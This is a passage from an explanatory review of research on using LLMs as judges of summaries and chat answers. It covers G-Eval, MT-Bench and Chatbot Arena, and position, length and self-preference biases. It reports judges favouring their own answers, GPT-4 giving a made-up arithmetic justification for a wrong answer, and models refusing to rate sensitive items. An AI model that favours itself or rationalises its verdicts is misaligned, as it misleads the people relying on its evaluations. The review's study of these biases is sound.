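The weighted score is the average of the 20 sampled replies, so it depends partly on chance. The first summary's ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their average has a standard error of 0.5/√20, or about 0.11. Small differences between two G-Eval scores may therefore disappear in a repeat run.

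### Results on summaries

The 1,600 summaries in SummEval cover 100 news articles, with 16 per article. The raters scored coherence (whether the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the facts match the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (whether the summary has the important points and nothing else). Liu and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation across the 16 summaries of each article, then averaged over the articles. UniEval, the best earlier measure in their comparison, is a smaller neural network trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality.

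| Measure | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average as published | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.401 | 0.409 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 | 0.514 | 0.536 |
| GPT-4, no weighting | 0.560 | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.519 |
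| GPT-4, no written steps | 0.564 | 0.493 | 0.483 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4, bare request for a score | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.465 |

GPT-4 beat UniEval on all four criteria, by only 0.007 on coherence and by 0.121 on relevance. With GPT-3.5, the same protocol did worse than UniEval, so the protocol alone doesn't explain the result.

The headline figure of 0.514 doesn't match the four correlations beside it, which average 0.536. An incomplete correction probably explains part of the gap. In Liu and colleagues' preprint of May 2023, GPT-4's correlation for fluency is 0.455, and the conference version of December raises it to 0.506 but keeps the old average. The preprint's four figures average 0.523, so 0.514 didn't match them either.

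Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, recalculated the correlations from the GPT-4 replies and code that Liu's team had released, and couldn't reproduce the published numbers. For fluency they got a Kendall's correlation of 0.457, well above the preprint's 0.378 but close to the corrected 0.455 in the conference version. On the other three criteria, their values were within 0.03 of the published ones.

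### Results on dialogue and factual errors

The second benchmark, Topical-Chat, has 60 conversations about interesting facts, with six possible replies to each. People rated the replies for naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness (whether the reply uses the fact supplied). G-Eval's average Spearman correlation with these ratings was 0.588 using GPT-4 and 0.585 using GPT-3.5, compared with 0.417 for UniEval.

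That lead may be much smaller than it looks. On Pearson's correlation, GPT-4 averaged 0.575 and UniEval 0.552, and UniEval was ahead on coherence and groundedness. UniEval's average drops from 0.552 on Pearson to 0.417 on Spearman, and no other measure in the comparison has a lower average on Spearman than on Pearson. Chiang and Lee noticed that the table's caption lists Spearman and Kendall, but its columns have the symbols for Pearson and Spearman. Kendall's values are usually well below Spearman's, so UniEval's 0.417 may be a Kendall figure in the wrong column. If it is, most of the apparent lead of 0.171 comes from comparing two different statistics.

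The third benchmark, QAGS, tests whether a judge can detect summaries that misstate the facts. G-Eval's prompt for it is a direct question about whether the summary contains a factual inconsistency. The summaries come from CNN/DailyMail, where they mostly reuse the article's wording, and XSum, where they reword it more heavily.

| Measure | Spearman, CNN/DailyMail | Spearman, XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
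| BARTScore | 0.680 | 0.159 | 0.420 |
| UniEval | 0.662 | 0.488 | 0.575 |
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.516 | 0.406 | 0.461 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.685 | 0.537 | 0.611 |

On CNN/DailyMail, GPT-4 did about as well as BARTScore, which scores a summary by the probability a language model assigns to its wording. BARTScore's Pearson correlation was clearly higher, though, at 0.735 against 0.631. BARTScore did very poorly on XSum, where a correct summary can be worded very differently from the article. GPT-4 also did worse on XSum, but still had the highest correlation of the measures tested.

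### What the written steps and the weighting added

The written steps raised GPT-4's correlation on SummEval by 0.009 (relevance) to 0.023 (fluency), and the weighting raised it by 0.001 (fluency) to 0.036 (relevance). Removing the task description, the criteria and the steps together lowered it more, by about 0.07 on average. GPT-4 achieved most of its agreement with people without G-Eval's additions, since it came close to UniEval even when simply asked for a score.

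Chiang and Lee tested the steps again with ChatGPT, the GPT-3.5 model of June 2023. The steps helped on three of the SummEval criteria, raising Pearson's correlation for coherence from 0.344 to 0.450, but lowered the correlation for fluency from 0.361 to 0.319. On Topical-Chat they made no significant difference to three criteria and made groundedness worse. Chiang and Lee were not surprised, because the steps often just paraphrase the criteria. Asking ChatGPT to analyse each summary before rating it, with no written steps, worked better, raising the correlation for coherence to 0.635.

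The evidence for weighting is stronger, and most of it came later. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the weighted average with the single most likely verdict, using four judge models on pairs of chat answers. The average matched the preferred answer more often in 92 of 120 comparisons. The gain was small for GPT-4o but large for some smaller models. When Llama-3.1-8B scored answers one at a time without giving an explanation, its accuracy on human-rated chat answers rose from 71.9% to 81.5%. Much of this gain came from breaking ties, since a tie earned only half a point. *JudgeMoE*, by a different team (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026), also found that weighted scores usually do better, and that the best rating scale varies with the judge and the data.

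Wang and colleagues found that reasoning before scoring often makes a judge worse, which seems to contradict Chiang and Lee. The conflict may come from how the two studies collected ratings, though they also used different models and tasks. Wang's team had the model write one explanation, then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each. Once the model had argued for a rating, it gave that rating nearly all the probability, so averaging barely changed the score. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 replies, each with its own explanation, so different lines of reasoning could still lead to different ratings.

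In Liu and colleagues' results, the weighting raised Spearman's correlation on all four SummEval criteria but lowered Kendall's on all four. They attribute the drop to ties, and τ-b can indeed be higher when a judge ties instead of guessing. Suppose people prefer one summary in each of 100 pairs, and a judge with weighted scores gets 70 right, for a τ-b of 0.40. On 40 of the 100 pairs it is only guessing, and it gets 20 of those right. If a judge with whole-number scores ties on those 40 and gets 50 of the other 60 right, its τ-b is (50 − 10)/√(60 × 100), or about 0.52, even though it has no extra information. In the earlier translation example, ties lowered τ-b because they replaced verdicts that were mostly right.

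### What a correlation of 0.5 means for one summary

A correlation of 0.5 is much better than ROUGE-L's 0.165, but it supports only weak conclusions about any single summary. If the judge's scores and the human scores together follow a bell-shaped (bivariate normal) distribution with correlation r, the chance that judge and people put two randomly chosen summaries in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

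With r = 0.5, two in three pairs would be in the right order, compared with one in two by chance. This figure is approximate because real ratings have ties and bunch near the top of the scale. It fits fairly well with the published average Kendall's tau of 0.418, which would mean 71% of pairs in the right order if there were no ties.

Predicting the human score of one summary is harder still. Knowing the judge's score leaves √(1 − r²) of the spread in human scores, which is 87% when r = 0.5. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, knowing the judge's score reduces it only to 0.69. A user who rejects a summary because G-Eval gave it 2.8 and another 3.1 runs a large risk of rejecting the better one.

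The scores are more useful for picking from a large set. Under the same assumptions, the summary the judge scores highest among the 16 will on average be half as far above the mean human rating as the one people rate highest. A summary picked at random would on average only match the mean.

Inconsistent human ratings explain some of the shortfall, but GPT-4's correlation of 0.547 for relevance is far below even Narayanan's ceiling of 0.84. The figure can also change drastically depending on who does the rating, as the comparison of experts and crowdworkers showed.

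The result may also not carry over to newer summaries, since *SummEval*'s summaries come from systems that predate LLMs. *References Matter* (2025) tested measures based on human references on SummEval and on a newer set that includes summaries by LLMs, and found generally lower correlations on the newer set. That study didn't test G-Eval, but good summaries differ less from one another, which makes them harder for any judge to rank. The sample size is another reason for caution. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites a 2021 study that found wide confidence intervals for the correlations between automatic measures and human ratings of summaries, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between versions of G-Eval deserve little weight.

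### The preference for machine-written summaries

Liu and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 favours text written by a language model. They took pairs of summaries of the same news article, one by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, that people had already compared. They sorted the pairs into three groups: those where people preferred the human-written summary, those where they preferred GPT-3.5's, and ties.

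GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries a higher average score than the freelancers' summaries in all three groups, including the one where people preferred the freelancers' work. Its scores still reflected human preferences to some extent, since the freelancers' summaries scored higher where people liked them better. The gaps were also small, at most a quarter of a point, since the chart of the averages covers only the range from 3.75 to 4.00.

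Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that good summaries are hard to evaluate, even for people. The raters of this collection agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07. The other is that GPT-4 may judge summaries by the same criteria that similar models use to write them, which would favour summaries like its own.

The low agreement among raters makes it hard to say that GPT-4 was wrong. A second set of raters might have sorted many of the pairs differently, so a recorded preference for the human summary means little here. But noise in the human ratings doesn't explain why GPT-4 leaned towards GPT-3.5. GPT-4 could have been biased, or GPT-3.5's summaries could have been slightly better on the criteria in the prompt, and this experiment can't show which. It also tested only one machine writer, from the same company as the judge, so it can't distinguish a preference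 for OpenAI's style from a preference for machine-written text in general.

Liu and colleagues call the test preliminary, but they see a danger in using such scores as a training reward. A model trained on scores from a judge with this bias would write more of the kind of text the judge already scores highly, whether or not readers like it.

### Later attempts to reproduce G-Eval

Several teams have since run G-Eval, or similar judges, on SummEval. Microsoft, where Liu's team worked, published an undated guide, *Evaluating the performance of LLM summarization prompts*, which reports results for GPT-4 with revised prompts and a revised program for reading the scores. Herserant and Guigue (2025), in *AllSummedUp*, ran G-Eval on two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small open models as judges of the same summaries, and Phi-4 did best overall. The figures below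 are all Spearman correlations, though the studies may have grouped the summaries differently.

| Judge | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original G-Eval | 0.582 | 0.507 | 0.506 | 0.547 |
| GPT-4, revised prompts | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.540 | 0.490 |
| Gemma-3-27B, G-Eval | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, G-Eval | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.48 |
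| Phi-4 | 0.619 | 0.555 | 0.423 | 0.482 |

A correlation of about 0.5 has held up for coherence, consistency and relevance, even with models that anyone can download. The main exception is Qwen's 0.38 for coherence. With GPT-4, the revised prompts gave an average correlation of 0.516, nearly the same as the published 0.514, but coherence and relevance fell while fluency rose. A judge can therefore get worse on the one criterion a user cares about even if its average doesn't change.

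On fluency, the two open models running G-Eval did no better than chance. Herserant and Guigue list different models, altered prompts and software versions as possible reasons for gaps between reproduced and published scores in general. The gaps they report for G-Eval appear to use UniEval's published scores as the baseline, so their raw correlations are the better guide. The fluency prompt is a plausible cause. Chiang and Lee found that the version Liu's team released uses a scale of 1 to 3, while the human raters used 1 to 5, and that its criteria differ from the raters' criteria. The prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation if GPT-4 reached about 0.5 with it. Phi-4's 0.423 shows that a small open model can judge fluency to some extent, so the failure probably comes from the combination of model and protocol.

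Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a different problem in the probability weighting. They ran the four SummEval prompts on seven open models and read the probabilities directly, as G-Eval's formula requires. Correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.63. A permitted rating was not the model's most likely next piece of text in any of the 44,800 readings.

This happens because G-Eval's form ends with a colon, after which a model normally writes a space before the number, but the scoring program looks up the probability of a digit without the space. On one Qwen model, the five digits used to score coherence typically had a combined probability of about 0.001%, while continuations that began with a space had over 99%. The program rescales the digits' probabilities to add up to 1, so the result looks like any other score.

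Some of these scores still correlated quite well with human ratings, so the leftover probabilities do carry information. When Guo and colleagues included the space and read the whole continuation, the correlation rose in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and criterion and fell in 9. Half of these differences were statistically significant. The original GPT-4 results don't have this problem, because Liu's team took the ratings from complete replies. Someone who runs G-Eval on an open model could have the problem without any visible sign, and might only discover it by checking the scores against human ratings.

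## The case from chat answers, Zheng et al. (2023)

No single set of criteria suits every kind of request chatbots answer, so people usually compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 picks the same answers as people. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time when ties were excluded, about as often as people agreed with one another. Agreement was lower when ties were included, and it depended heavily on which chatbots were being compared.

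### The questions and the voters

The first of two data sets, MT-Bench, has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. Zheng's team wrote ten for each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities. They chose the categories after studying what users asked on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, according to a post by LMSYS, the research organisation that ran the site (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). The follow-ups test whether a chatbot can handle a conversation. After the travel blog post about Hawaii, for example, the user asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

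Six chatbots answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The voters were 58 people, mostly graduate students, who earned $20 for judging 20 questions. They compared two anonymous chatbots at a time, voting first on the answers to the opening question and then on the answers to the follow-up. Their instructions were nearly the same as GPT-4's judging prompt, with an added request to use the tie button sparingly. They cast about 3,300 votes, which LMSYS made public in *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023).

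The second data set is a sample of 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed chatbots, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. Visitors are unpaid and don't have to register. The votes covered nine models and came from 2,114 IP addresses.

### Agreement with and without ties

GPT-4 compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order. An answer won only if GPT-4 chose it both times. Zheng and colleagues calculated the agreement rate in two ways. One leaves out every comparison in which either verdict was a tie or GPT-4's verdict changed with the order. The other keeps all comparisons and counts a changed verdict as a tie.

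| Who is compared | Ties left out | Comparisons | Ties counted | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people, opening questions | 85% | 859 | 66% | 1,343 |
| People and people, opening questions | 81% | 479 | 63% | 721 |
| GPT-4 and people, follow-ups | 85% | 864 | 66% | 1,325 |
| People and people, follow-ups | 82% | 474 | 67% | 707 |

The 85% agreement rate for opening questions covers only 859 of 1,343 votes, or 64%. In the other 484, the person, GPT-4, or both called a tie. The two published rates imply that GPT-4 and the person agreed in only about a third of these. The same calculation gives about 27% for agreement between people, so leaving out ties raises both agreement rates by about the same amount.

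GPT-4's four-point lead over people may be due to chance. Even if all the votes were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, and it is probably larger because the same raters and questions recur. When ties were counted on the follow-up questions, people agreed with one another slightly more often than with GPT-4. A fair summary is therefore that GPT-4 did about as well as people.

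GPT-4 was 5 points below the 90% upper limit for a judge when ties were excluded, and 15 points below the 81% limit when they were included. Those limits depend on how often individuals agreed with the majority, but the 1,343 votes cover only about 820 different comparisons, so the "majority" was often one or two people. When two people disagree, each gets half credit for agreeing with the majority. With two voters, the limit is therefore halfway between the human agreement rate and 100%, which gives 90.5% and 81.5%. Larger panels might have lowered the limits and left GPT-4 closer to them.

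Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 newer judges on the same votes and warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench amounts to a kappa of only about 0.48. That kappa probably includes ties, which the 85% figure leaves out. Without ties, if the two verdicts are equally common, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70, as in the earlier example of texts labelled good or poor. With ties as a third, equally common verdict, 66% agreement gives (0.66 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.49. A kappa near 0.5 is still the better summary for anyone who needs a judge to recognise when two answers are equally good.

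GPT-4 also graded each answer separately from 1 to 10. Converted into comparisons, these grades matched human judgments on opening questions 85% of the time when ties were excluded and 60% when they were included. Grading produced more ties than pairwise comparison did because two answers could get the same grade.

### What the Arena votes add

On the Arena sample, GPT-4 agreed with visitors 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included. GPT-3.5 and Claude seem to have agreed with visitors nearly as often as GPT-4 when ties were excluded.

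| Judge | Ties left out | Share of votes this covers | Ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87% | 63% | 64% |
| GPT-4, grading answers separately | 85% | 59% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 51% | 54% |
| Claude | 84% | 48% | 53% |

The weaker judges changed their verdicts more often when the answers swapped places. Each change counted as a tie, so those comparisons were left out of the first column. The remaining cases, in which the judge had a firm preference, were probably easier. Out of roughly 3,060 votes, GPT-4 chose the same winner as the visitor about 1,690 times, GPT-3.5 about 1,300 times and Claude about 1,240 times. A judge can therefore have a high agreement rate because it rarely gives a usable verdict, so the share of cases covered should be reported with the rate.

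A judge that almost never calls a tie has the opposite problem. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 read each pair of answers once, in random order, and called a tie in only 4.25% of single-question cases. It picked the same winner as the voter 2,298 times and the opposite winner 1,102 times, so they agreed in 68% of the cases where both chose a winner. Reading each pair in both orders would probably have turned some of the disagreements into ties. The questions and chatbots were also different, so the low number of ties can't explain the whole gap between 68% and 87%.

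The Arena sample has no figure for agreement between people, because only one person voted on each conversation. Later studies measured this agreement by asking experts to judge some of the conversations that users had voted on. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues found that users agreed with experts 72% to 83% of the time, experts with one another 79% to 90%, and users with GPT-4 about 76%. In *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, counting ties lowered agreement between people too. Agreement between users and experts fell from 72% to 56%, and agreement among experts fell from 77% to 59%.

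These votes are a reasonable but noisy standard for what visitors like. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that some visitors may vote carelessly and others have to choose between answers they can barely tell apart. The two kinds of vote look the same in the data, so researchers can't easily remove the careless ones. The standard may also shift, since *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) finds that Arena voters have become more demanding over time.

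### Agreement depends on how close the chatbots are

Zheng and colleagues also calculated GPT-4's agreement with people separately for each pair of chatbots, leaving out ties. Agreement was about 70% when the two chatbots won about equally often, and nearly 100% when one won far more often.

The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of chatbots, just as pairwise accuracy depends on the mix of translation systems. Many of the comparisons behind the 85% were easy, because eight of the 15 possible pairs in MT-Bench matched one of the four stronger chatbots with Alpaca or LLaMA. GPT-4, scoring from 1 to 10, gave Alpaca an average of 4.53 and LLaMA 2.61, while each of the other four averaged at least 6.39.

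Developers usually want to compare systems that are close, such as two versions of the same chatbot. Suppose people prefer version A in 55% of the cases where they have a preference, and the judge agrees with them 70% of the time, whichever version they prefer. The judge will pick A in

0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.52

of those cases. A lead of 55 to 45 shrinks to 52 to 48. To put the result two standard errors away from an even split takes about 400 human votes, but about 2,500 verdicts from the judge. MT-Bench offers only 160 comparisons between two chatbots, counting follow-ups, so it is too small to settle a contest this close with either kind of vote.

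The calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes favour neither version. If the judge slightly prefers A's style or length, more verdicts will only measure that preference more precisely. A preference worth three percentage points in B's favour would reverse the result.

The low agreement on close pairs, 70%, may not reflect a weakness in GPT-4, because people probably also disagree more about answers of similar quality. Zheng and colleagues don't report human agreement for each pair of chatbots, so we can't tell how far 70% is from the rate at which people agree with each other. This problem has probably grown, since Chiang and colleagues describe how the Arena later concentrated its votes on chatbots of similar strength, which took more votes to separate.

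### Position bias and answer swapping

Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer shown in a particular place. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of the 80 opening questions twice, producing pairs of similar answers. Each judge then compared the answers in each pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
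|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

The remaining replies were in the wrong format. Claude's consistency rose to 56.2% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so part of its bias came from the label "Assistant A". GPT-4's explanations did not reveal its position bias. In one example, about business etiquette in Japan, it said that whichever answer came first was more detailed.

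This test was deliberately hard, since even people would struggle to choose between some of the answers. When the answers came from different chatbots, GPT-4 was consistent in 67.5% of cases comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude, and in 98.8% comparing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, later tested 15 judges and also found that position bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers, and only weakly on the length of the text. Position bias is therefore most harmful in close comparisons, where LLM judges already agree least with people.

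GPT-4's consistency also varied by subject, from 86% of comparisons on mathematics and coding to 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and GPT-4 often made confident mistakes in mathematics.

To handle position bias in their main experiments, Zheng and colleagues had the judge compare each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and declared a winner only if both verdicts matched. This doubles the number of judgments, and when the verdicts differ, it replaces an unreliable win with a tie rather than recovering the correct verdict. For large tests, they also suggest showing each pair only once, in random order, which takes half as many judgments. If the judge sometimes picks the first answer regardless of quality, each system benefits about equally often, so the average win rates move towards 50% but neither system gains an advantage.

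Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but agreement with people hardly changed and each request cost four times as much. The same examples shifted GPT-3.5's bias from favoring the first answer to favoring the second.

Newer judges still need to be run with the answers in both orders. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges chose between two summaries at a time and could not call a tie. Swapping the order reversed 24% of verdicts for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. The direction of the bias also varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict after a swap in 908 cases, and in 794 of them it chose whichever answer came second. A correction that assumes a preference for the first answer would make such a judge worse.

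Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's share of wins for the first answer differed from one half. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen gave almost identical verdicts when it repeated the test, so repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal position bias. A gap near zero doesn't prove that a judge is consistent, because a judge whose verdicts change equally often in both directions would also score zero.

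### Padded answers

Zheng and colleagues tested whether judges reward length for its own sake. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the new list in front of the original, so that every point in the list appeared twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two.

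Zheng and colleagues already told judges to ignore length in the standard prompt, and the only other remedy they offered was using a stronger judge. Their test covers only repetition, so a judge could pass it and still prefer an answer padded with true but unnecessary detail.

People may like longer answers too. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents a tool for inspecting evaluation results, found that answer length in the MT-Bench votes was strongly correlated with winning under both GPT-4 and the human raters. Some of this advantage is presumably deserved, since a fuller answer is often better. A judge that ignored length entirely might match people less well. To show a bias, researchers need to find that the judge favours length more than people do, or favours it when the extra text adds nothing.

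On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). They conclude that length bias has become much smaller, at least with their prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the *InspectorRAGet* result on the same benchmark. If people tend to prefer longer answers, the verdicts of a judge that agrees with them should also show some correlation with length. The results may differ because the two teams calculated them differently, so the near-zero figures are weak evidence that length bias has gone away.

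### Favouring its own answers

Zheng and colleagues compared each chatbot's win rate under LLM judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude gave itself a 25% higher one. GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Because the judges also favoured some other chatbots and the data were limited, they couldn't tell whether the models were showing self-preference. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

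Later researchers found better controls for self-preference. A judge that gets a question wrong may also fail to recognize other models' wrong answers to it, and this can look like a preference for its own answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked how often the judge still chose it. On average, this general difficulty with wrong answers accounted for about 90% of the self-preference measured in four earlier studies. On one set of open-ended requests, Gemma-2-9B had given its own inferior answers an average 43.5% chance of being better, and 22.9 percentage points of this remained after the correction.

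The remaining bias is probably worst on tasks the judge is worst at. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that judges still favoured their own wrong answers, particularly on problems they were bad at solving. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the other judges did. Some models writing better answers can't explain this, because the judges were ranking the same answers. Roytburg's explanation is still possible, since a judge may repeat the mistake it made when answering.

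Zheng and colleagues proposed no remedy for self-preference. One later option is to combine judges from different companies. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) averaged the scores of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. The Pearson correlation with the Arena's ranking was 0.917 for this group and 0.817 for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while Arena visitors ranked it fourth. The three smaller models together cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4. Models with similar training may still share some biases, however.

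### Grading mathematics

GPT-4 could misjudge a sum that it was able to solve. In one example, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 got the total right when asked separately, but as a judge it accepted a chatbot's answer of $295 and wrote out a faulty addition to support it.

Zheng et al. (2023) tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten math questions answered by LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, giving 20 verdicts, and a verdict counted as a failure if it accepted a wrong answer.

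| Prompt | Failures out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 14 |
| Solve the problem first, then judge | 6 |
| Solve it separately, then judge with that solution as the reference | 3 |

Solving the problem first helped less because the two chatbots' answers were still in the prompt, and GPT-4 sometimes copied a mistake from one of them into its own working. The third method avoids this by having GPT-4 solve the problem before it is given either answer. No person has to write a reference, but if GPT-4 gets the problem wrong, its reference could make the judging worse. Ten questions are too few to give a precise failure rate, though the drop from 14 to 3 is large enough to suggest that the method works.

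### The conclusion and its limits

Zheng and colleagues conclude that strong LLM judges agree with expert and public preferences as often as people agree with each other, which makes them a practical alternative to human ratings. They also argue that GPT-4 can help people judge better. When a rater's MT-Bench vote differed from GPT-4's, the website showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters found the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. On this view, people can see the case for either answer in many of the disagreements, so those aren't mistakes by GPT-4.

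The 75% is weaker evidence than it seems. Raters saw an argument for only one side, and GPT-4 could write a plausible argument for either, as it did when the two answers about Japan were swapped. A fairer test would also have shown raters an explanation for the opposite verdict, or one written by another person.

This step may also have affected the main result. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the agreement rates from votes cast before or after raters saw GPT-4's explanations. If the rates are based on the later votes, and raters changed 34% of the non-tied votes that differed from GPT-4's, an initial agreement of about 77% would have risen to the published 85%. Agreement between people would probably have risen too, because the changes all moved votes towards GPT-4's verdicts. The Arena result doesn't have this problem, since its visitors voted without seeing a judge's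 opinion.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested helpfulness and largely ignored safety, including honesty and harmlessness. They also combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one verdict, so an agreement rate can't show which of these GPT-4 judges well. They call their remedies for bias preliminary, and recommend using LLM judges alongside tests of knowledge and reasoning that have known answers. In announcing the results, LMSYS said that LLM judges can stand in for human preferences "if used carefully", but warned that the judges still make mistakes, especially in mathematics and reasoning.

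## The case for checking each task, and where agreement is highest and lowest

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) offers the widest evidence for the view that success on one task doesn't guarantee success on the next, so researchers have to show agreement for each task. The paper reports that LLM judges are reliable on some tasks, but that agreement varied with the property being judged, the expertise of the human raters and the origin of the text. It concludes that an LLM judge needs a careful check against human ratings before anyone relies on it. Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from chat answers that strong LLM judges can stand in for people.

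### Eleven models on twenty data sets

Bavaresco and colleagues collected 20 existing data sets of human ratings, with more than 70,000 items. The items include translations, summaries, recipes, dialogue, steps of mathematical reasoning and conversations that might be unsafe. Eleven LLMs, from small open models to GPT-4o, rated the same items. When the human raters' instructions were available, the researchers used them as the prompt and added a line telling the model to choose a permitted answer and not to explain.

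The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa for labels, such as toxic or not toxic, and Spearman's correlation for graded ratings. GPT-4o averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a Spearman's correlation of 0.50, but its results on individual data sets ranged from excellent to worse than chance. The table shows GPT-4o's scores and the range across the six models that nearly always gave a usable answer. The last column shows how well one human rater matches the group's combined ratings, where the data allow.

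| What is judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Range of six models | One person and the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, ordinary cases | kappa | 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.84 | – |
| Following instructions, adversarial cases | kappa | 0.58 | 0.06 to 0.58 | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | kappa | 0.72 | 0.13 to 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | kappa | −0.24 | −0.24 to −0.09 | 0.27 |
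| Steps of mathematical reasoning | Spearman | 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.83 | – |
| Recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.32 to 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Translation, English–German, 2020 | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.20 to 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Translation, English–German, 2023 | Spearman | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.23 | – |
| Summaries (SummEval) | Spearman | 0.35 | 0.19 to 0.54 | – |
| Chat replies (Topical-Chat) | Spearman | 0.26 | 0.13 to 0.28 | 0.56 |

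A judge can exceed the figure in the last column, as GPT-4o did on recipes, although Bavaresco and colleagues call it an upper bound. GPT-4o beat that figure or came within 0.03 of it in only 3 of the 14 comparisons that have one, so disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

The two translation rows involve the same pair of languages and the same kind of task, yet GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments fell from 0.63 on the 2020 data to 0.22 on the 2023 data. For Chinese–English, it fell from 0.54 to 0.17. The study doesn't explain these drops, which may have occurred because the 2023 systems were closer in quality. A developer who had checked GPT-4o on the 2020 data would have greatly overestimated its agreement with humans on the 2023 data.

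The protocol also affects agreement. On Topical-Chat, G-Eval reached an average of 0.588 with GPT-4, more than twice the 0.26 that Bavaresco's team found for GPT-4o. The two studies used partly different criteria, and G-Eval averaged 20 replies while Bavaresco's team took one short answer, so some of the low figures may be due more to the simple protocol than to the model's limits. But Bavaresco's team also tried worked examples, reworded prompts and reasoning before the rating, and none of these consistently improved agreement.

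Agreement was lowest on safety ratings. On a medical safety data set, all six models had a kappa between −0.03 and 0.01. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to the models' safety training, since the models often refused to rate sensitive material or gave an explanation instead. The researchers replaced each unusable answer with a random one, which pulls kappa towards zero. That may explain the medical result, but it can't explain GPT-4o's kappa of −0.24 on the chatbot conversations, where its labels must have differed from people's in some systematic way.

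The study has no pairwise comparisons, so it doesn't directly test the protocol that Zheng and colleagues recommended. Its models also date from 2024 or earlier.

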